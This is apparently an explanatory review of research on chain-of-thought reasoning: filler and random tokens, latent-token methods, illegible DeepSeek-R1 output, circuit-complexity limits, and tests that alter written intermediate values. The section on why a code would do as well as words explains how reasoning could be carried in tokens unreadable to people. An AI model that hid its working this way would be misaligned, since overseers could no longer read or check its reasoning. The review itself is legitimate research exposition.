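The model also still used words. Asked for the area and height of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, it wrote its string of new tokens, then named Heron's formula, gave the area as 84 and calculated the height as 2 × 84 ÷ 14 = 12. On AIME 2025 it wrote an average of 3,438 tokens per problem, at most 128 of which could be new tokens, so much of its reasoning there may have been in the answer. The new tokens replaced the long rationale, but the short verbal working that remained could account for some of the accuracy.

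Shuffling the new tokens before the model answered lowered its accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level before training. Shuffling the lines of a written rationale lowered the verbal model's accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning made the order of the new tokens matter more, since shuffling them had lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points beforehand. The researchers take this as a sign that the model combines the tokens in a structured way, as in a language. But part of the loss may come from giving the model sequences unlike any it had learned to write.

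The model learned from written reasoning throughout the early rounds. Without it, reinforcement learning alone left the model at 82.0%, slightly worse than before training, and no other vocabulary size from 1 to 512 tokens gave a better result. The researchers suggest that much more reinforcement learning might work without written reasoning, but in their experiments the model learned to use meaningless tokens only by first compressing reasoning that people can read.

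### Reasoning that never becomes a token

A model can also reason without writing out tokens. Normally it converts the activations of its last layer into a token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. Coconut, a method introduced in 2024, instead uses the activations themselves as the next input, called a latent token. Unlike a filler dot, a latent token carries the model's results back to the first layer, so a chain of them can in principle support a long series of dependent steps.

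Coconut also learns from written reasoning. Training begins with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces them one by one with latent tokens until no written steps are left. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which trains a model to match the internal states of a model that reasons in words.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained two small models with both methods, using six latent tokens. They tested the models on arithmetic problems based on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic task in which the model works out which category something belongs to from a chain of "is a" statements.

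| Method | Arithmetic: GPT-2 | Arithmetic: Llama 3.2 1B | Logic: GPT-2 | Logic: Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

On the logic task, latent reasoning appears to beat written reasoning. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short, the models almost always gave the same answers on logic tasks, even with no latent tokens. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers settled. The latent reasoning result casts doubt on an earlier proposal that Coconut explores many branches of a logic problem in parallel.

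Latent reasoning's advantage over direct answering came from the training. Models that reason in latent tokens learn from worked solutions, but the models that answer directly had never seen any. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used the same data to train models that could answer directly, reason in writing or reason in latent tokens. On the logic tasks, direct answering then scored within 0.4 points of latent reasoning. On arithmetic, latent reasoning scored between 2.4 points lower and 5.9 points higher than direct answering, while written reasoning scored 3.5 to 29.3 points higher than latent reasoning.

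In the original arithmetic models, though, cutting the sequence of latent tokens short did change the answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each latent token into the ten ordinary tokens it most resembled, then searched these for the steps of a known solution. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The values 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the latent tokens in that order. Depending on the model, the search found a complete solution for 65 to 93% of correct answers. It found one less often when the answer was wrong, which suggests that the matches are not coincidence. Where these models use their latent tokens, they mostly seem to go through the same steps a person would write down.

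In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut in larger models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on many subjects, using reasoning they had produced either for the same question or for a different one.

| Model | Written: own | Written: exchanged | Latent: own | Latent: exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
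| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping in latent tokens from another question barely affected accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues describe the tokens as placeholders. The tokens did have some effect, since the swap changed 8 to 23% of answers. The models had learned latent reasoning from a logic dataset, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent tokens unnecessary for that kind of task. The test questions also mostly required knowledge. A model trained on arithmetic might depend on latent tokens more. Swapping written reasoning caused large drops in accuracy, but these don't measure how useful the reasoning was, because a rationale for another question can name the wrong option and mislead the model.

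### Learning without a verbal teacher

Models don't always need written reasoning to learn from. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to use latent tokens, with training data that gave only the answers. One task was parity, in which the model receives 20 values, each +1 or −1, and has to give the product of a hidden set of ten. The product changes sign if any one of the ten does, so knowing only part of the set doesn't help. A model trained directly on the full problem stayed at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

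Gatmiry and colleagues instead began with problems in which almost all values were fixed at +1, and let one more vary at each stage. Once the model had mastered a stage, its final activations became a new latent token for the next. If that token holds the product of the values so far, the model needs only one more multiplication:

product of k + 1 values = product of k values × the next value

Accuracy stayed close to 100% through all 20 stages with this method, but it fell steadily with the same sequence of problems and no latent tokens. Similar training also worked for adding long numbers and for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

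These models learned useful intermediate steps that nobody had written out for them. But the researchers supplied the decomposition indirectly, by arranging the problems so that each stage required one more step. Problems are easy to arrange this way for parity, but much harder for ordinary word problems, where the next simplest version is often unclear.

### Unreadable passages in DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained this way, mixed languages in its reasoning. In 2025 a researcher who posts as Jozdien reported that its successor, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote gibberish while answering science questions, including the phrase "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern". If such text helped the model, it would be a naturally occurring example of reasoning in tokens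 that mean nothing to people.

The blogger nostalgebraist suspected a technical fault. Several companies run R1 on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make the model produce what looks like random tokens. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's code with R1 hosted by a different company. The model had three attempts at each of 100 GPQA Diamond questions, without the answer options, and GPT-4o rated how hard the reasoning was to read.

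| | Original server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the original reasoning was least readable, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the new server. Jozdien accepted that the original server had probably contaminated the results and that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing the effect in open models, although researchers have observed illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models. It also notes limits to using a language model to judge readability.

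Jozdien and nostalgebraist still disagree about whether the gibberish helped the model. Jozdien argues that it could help, though less than readable reasoning, and notes that readability had little overall correlation with correctness in 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. The comparison between servers can't settle this, because a faulty server could produce both the gibberish and the wrong answers without one causing the other. A better test would stop the model where its reasoning becomes unreadable and make it answer from there. If accuracy were the same as with the full text, as nostalgebraist expects, the gibberish would have contributed nothing. The rerun did not include this test.

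## When must the intermediate text carry information?

A small transformer learned to solve 3SUM with only dots before its answer, but on competition problems, counting to 300 gave Claude Opus 4.5 only 13% of the improvement that written reasoning did. This may be partly because 3SUM splits into independent parts, while the steps of an ordinary solution build on each other. Theorists have worked out what transformers can do with each kind of problem, which helps to explain when meaningless tokens can replace written reasoning.

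### How many steps in a row?

Filler tokens add positions but no layers, whereas a token that the model writes takes its results back to the first layer. For a model with L layers, the longest possible chain of dependent stages is therefore:

- L if the model answers immediately
- L after any number of filler tokens
- L × (T + 1) if the model first writes T tokens of its own

With 60 layers, 100 dots leave the limit at 60, while 100 written tokens raise it to 6,060.

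Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates to find out which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates can take any number of inputs, and some output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so these circuits can count. They can also add, multiply and sort.

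The class NC¹, which theorists believe is larger than TC⁰, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. It includes the problem of tracking any system with a fixed number of possible states through a long series of changes. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question as open. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain-of-thought inside TC⁰.

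### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much expressive power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory; they found no specific problem where this many steps help |
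| In proportion to n | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is also a power of n |

The proofs are about a slightly idealised transformer whose numbers have just enough bits to count the positions in the text. The results about what written steps make possible also assume that attention splits its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens, that a token can't attend to itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. The results about what transformers cannot do don't need these three changes, but the claim that a transformer needs written steps to track states assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

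Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result more directly in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. It computes one gate at a time, writes down the result, and looks it up when computing a later gate that uses it. Their transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real models do, but unlike real models it can have different parameters for each input length. They argue that their theory explains why dots did not help LaMDA in the 2022 controls.

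The proof also explains why a very short chain adds little. Ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, can form only 1,024 chains, so a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the self-consistent one. With 100 such tokens there are about 10³⁰ chains, far too many to try.

Both sets of results show that suitable parameters exist. They don't show that training will find them.

### What filler adds

Filler still helps with problems inside TC⁰. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) treat filler as a chain of thought in which every token is a blank known in advance. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and enough blanks can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others. Each blank stores the result for one combination of inputs. For 12 numbers taken three at a time, 12³ = 1,728 blanks are enough to cover every combination at once.

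London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that some transformers need filler to reach this level of expressivity. They also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, which the models learned with filler but apparently could not learn without it. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the limits on what transformers can compute with filler hold across different kinds of attention and different widths, but depend on how precisely the model stores numbers and how many layers it has.

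Random tokens chosen independently of the problem face the same limit as dots. More generally, He and colleagues proved that if a model's reasoning is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on the content of that reasoning, the model can do no better than the best fixed-depth circuit, however it was trained.

A model can also get around the limit without writing text, by running the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with blanks can solve problems believed to lie outside TC⁰ this way if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length.

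### Five objects and a list of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a model must work out their final order from a list of positions to swap. It could keep track by writing the current order, or a code number for that order, after each line of the list. The last column shows what happens if random tokens replace this text.

| Line of the list | Order in letters | Order in an arbitrary code | Random token |
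|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | 57 | lamp |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 112 | seven |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | B E C D A | 9 | river |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C E B D A | 74 | of |

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. If all are equally likely, it takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits, to say which one is current. The information that a token passes on is the uncertainty about the order before reading the token minus the uncertainty after reading it:

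- Written order: 6.9 − 0 = 6.9 bits
- Random token: 6.9 − 6.9 = 0 bits

These figures assume a long list in which some lines leave the objects where they are. If every line is a swap, the number of lines rules out half the orders, because each swap moves the objects from one set of 60 orders to the other. The written order then carries only 5.9 bits. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that some language models use this shortcut. They first rule out orders by whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then work out which of the remaining orders is right.

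The list of swaps already determines the final order, so strictly speaking the written orders add no new information. They save the model from having to work everything out again. A model that can read the order after line 99 has one swap left to do, instead of the 100 it would have if a random token replaced that order.

### Why a code would do as well as words

The code numbers in the table look as meaningless to a reader as the random tokens, but each code number depends on the order of the objects. A model that has learned the code can continue from 112 just as well as from B A C D E. To do this, it would need to know how each of the 10 possible swaps changes each of the 120 codes, a total of 1,200 facts. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so one token per line would be more than enough to encode the order. IBM's researchers taught Qwen3 to reason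 with 64 reserved tokens, and with that many, each line would need two.

The model needs the information, but not necessarily in a human language. Letters and words have the practical advantage that a language model has already learned them.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) presents a general view of written reasoning by comparing the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Anything they need later has to be on the board, in any notation they will understand again. Likewise, a language model carries its results from one token to the next only in the text. Real systems also store activations from earlier tokens to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.

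Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, so that the written sequence would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work equally well, but a reader who assumed these were the Catalan numbers would be wrong about every one. The reader also couldn't tell from the numbers how the program calculated them. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text can be essential to an answer without explaining how the model reached it.

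This way of thinking about reasoning text explains how scrambled or unreadable text could still be useful, but it doesn't show that today's models use hidden codes. It also suggests a test. If the text stores intermediate results, changing one should change what follows.

### Changing the stored values

Zhu, Wang and Sui (*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, 2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it to multiply numbers and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. Trained to answer directly, the model began to struggle at three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers, but with written steps it was almost always right.

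They then removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the multiplication steps, leaving only numbers and symbols. The model did as well, and sometimes better. It also did about as well on multiplication when they replaced the digits of each small result with a single special vector. On the grids, where the stored numbers were larger, such vectors lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

For the main test, the researchers changed one number in the model's working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one case, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The first step, 3 × 7 = 21, leaves a carry of 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model answered 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what the altered carry should produce.

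The altered number had the predicted effect in 7,383 of 9,999 multiplications (74%). In about half of the failures, the model took a shortcut. When multiplying by 1, for example, it sometimes copied the other number and ignored the altered carry. The values in the text therefore usually control the result, but some of the written working has no effect on it.

Random tokens can be harmful. When a random number replaces an intermediate result, it becomes the input to the next step, so it can be worse than a row of dots.

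Zhu and colleagues also tested how few intermediate results a model can write before its accuracy drops. In five-by-five grids, they merged neighbouring results so that the model stored 9 values instead of 25 and had to do up to three times as much work between stored values. Accuracy barely changed for results of one or two digits but fell almost to zero for larger ones. A model can skip intermediate steps only if it can do the skipped work in one pass.

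### Tests with rearrangements

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a task like the list of swaps, in which each instruction can rearrange five objects in any way. Even shallow models solved the task with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers.

Worked steps also give a model more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the intermediate orders without being able to read them back. These did worse than models that could read them, so the extra training signal was not enough, and the models needed to reuse what they had written.

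He and colleagues tested random tokens directly. They used the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce, which removes the odd-or-even shortcut. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth circuit can do noticeably better on long enough lists than guessing, which is right 1.67% of the time. Small transformers that wrote the current order after each instruction were 100% accurate on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written orders with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%.

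This is the clearest evidence that random tokens can't always replace a model's own reasoning. It applies only to the text before the answer, not to demonstrations.

Models that had never learned to write steps are a fairer test of what a single pass can do. They could follow about 8 instructions with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. These numbers grow quickly because a model can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of following the instructions one at a time. A list of 128 instructions needs only seven rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a number of layers proportional to log n, where n is the length of the list, is enough for any problem of this kind, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes the same limit.

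The theory implies that any fixed number of layers will eventually be too few, but it doesn't predict when, which is the main weakness of applying it to real models. If each round took four layers, a 60-layer model could manage 15 rounds, enough for 32,768 instructions, and most word problems have far fewer steps.

Large models fail much earlier. He and colleagues described the same task to Qwen3 models as a series of rotations of an object. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave the right final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no reasoning, no model scored above 3%, even after four rotations. The models did equally badly on two similar tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly. The more likely explanation is therefore that they had never learned to do any of these tasks in one pass, though He and colleagues present the rotation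 result as confirming their theory. In practice, what a model has learned seems to limit it well before its number of layers does.

### When the training data leaves gaps

Written steps can also help when depth is not the problem. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes this to the training data. A page about France gives its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages connect France's capital with a climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may do better if it first writes "Paris", because each step then uses a connection it saw in training.

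In general, suppose a model has seen A together with B, and B together with C, but never A with C. It can still estimate how A affects C by going through every possible value of B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

If B matches A 90% of the time and C matches B 90% of the time, then C matches A 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that has never seen A and C together might guess 50%. For chains of variables in which only neighbours appear together in training, Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than answering directly. Their proof assumes an ideal learner that makes an even guess for pairs it has never seen.

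They also trained small transformers on artificial data with 100 variables. When each training example showed a few closely related variables, the models made much better predictions about pairs they had not seen together if they first generated the variables in between. Generating the same number of irrelevant variables gave no such benefit. For pairs that had appeared together in training, direct predictions were already almost perfect. When the examples showed nearly all the variables at once, intermediate steps hardly helped.

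The irrelevant variables served much the same purpose as random tokens in other experiments, and they did not help even though they came from the same training distribution as the useful ones. But the variables could only be 0 or 1, and real language models have more ways to make up for a missing step. Some can now connect two facts without writing down the first, as Gemini 3 Pro did on about half of the questions in Greenblatt's tests.

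### Which benchmarks can test this?

Only tasks on which CoT clearly helps can test whether reasoning text is necessary. In the published comparisons that Sprague and colleagues collected in 2024, CoT raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, it raised average accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

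Their experiments also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. CoT mainly helped with carrying it out, which fits the idea that written text stores intermediate results. A conventional program did better than CoT at solving the equations the model wrote.

In the same experiments, CoT made little or no difference to how the 2024 models did on several well-known benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, PIQA and SiQA, which test common sense; WinoGrande, which tests language understanding; the ARC science questions; and questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. That makes these benchmarks too shallow for such a test, even though many people find the LSAT questions hard.

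Harder mathematics is a better test of whether the text carries information. In 2026, He and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish their reasoning, replaced it with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME24 and 69 on AIME25. With only the first half of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the AIME24 problems, and that half already stated the answer to 38% of the AIME24 problems.

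These drops show how much the models depend on their written reasoning, but they don't show that every transformer would depend on it. Nobody knows how well the best fixed-depth circuit could do on MATH-500, and the share of problems solved without writing anything varies by model. It was 13 to 33% for these four models, and highest for the largest. A study of random tokens on MATH-500 would have to exclude those problems, since a model can solve them whatever text comes before the answer.
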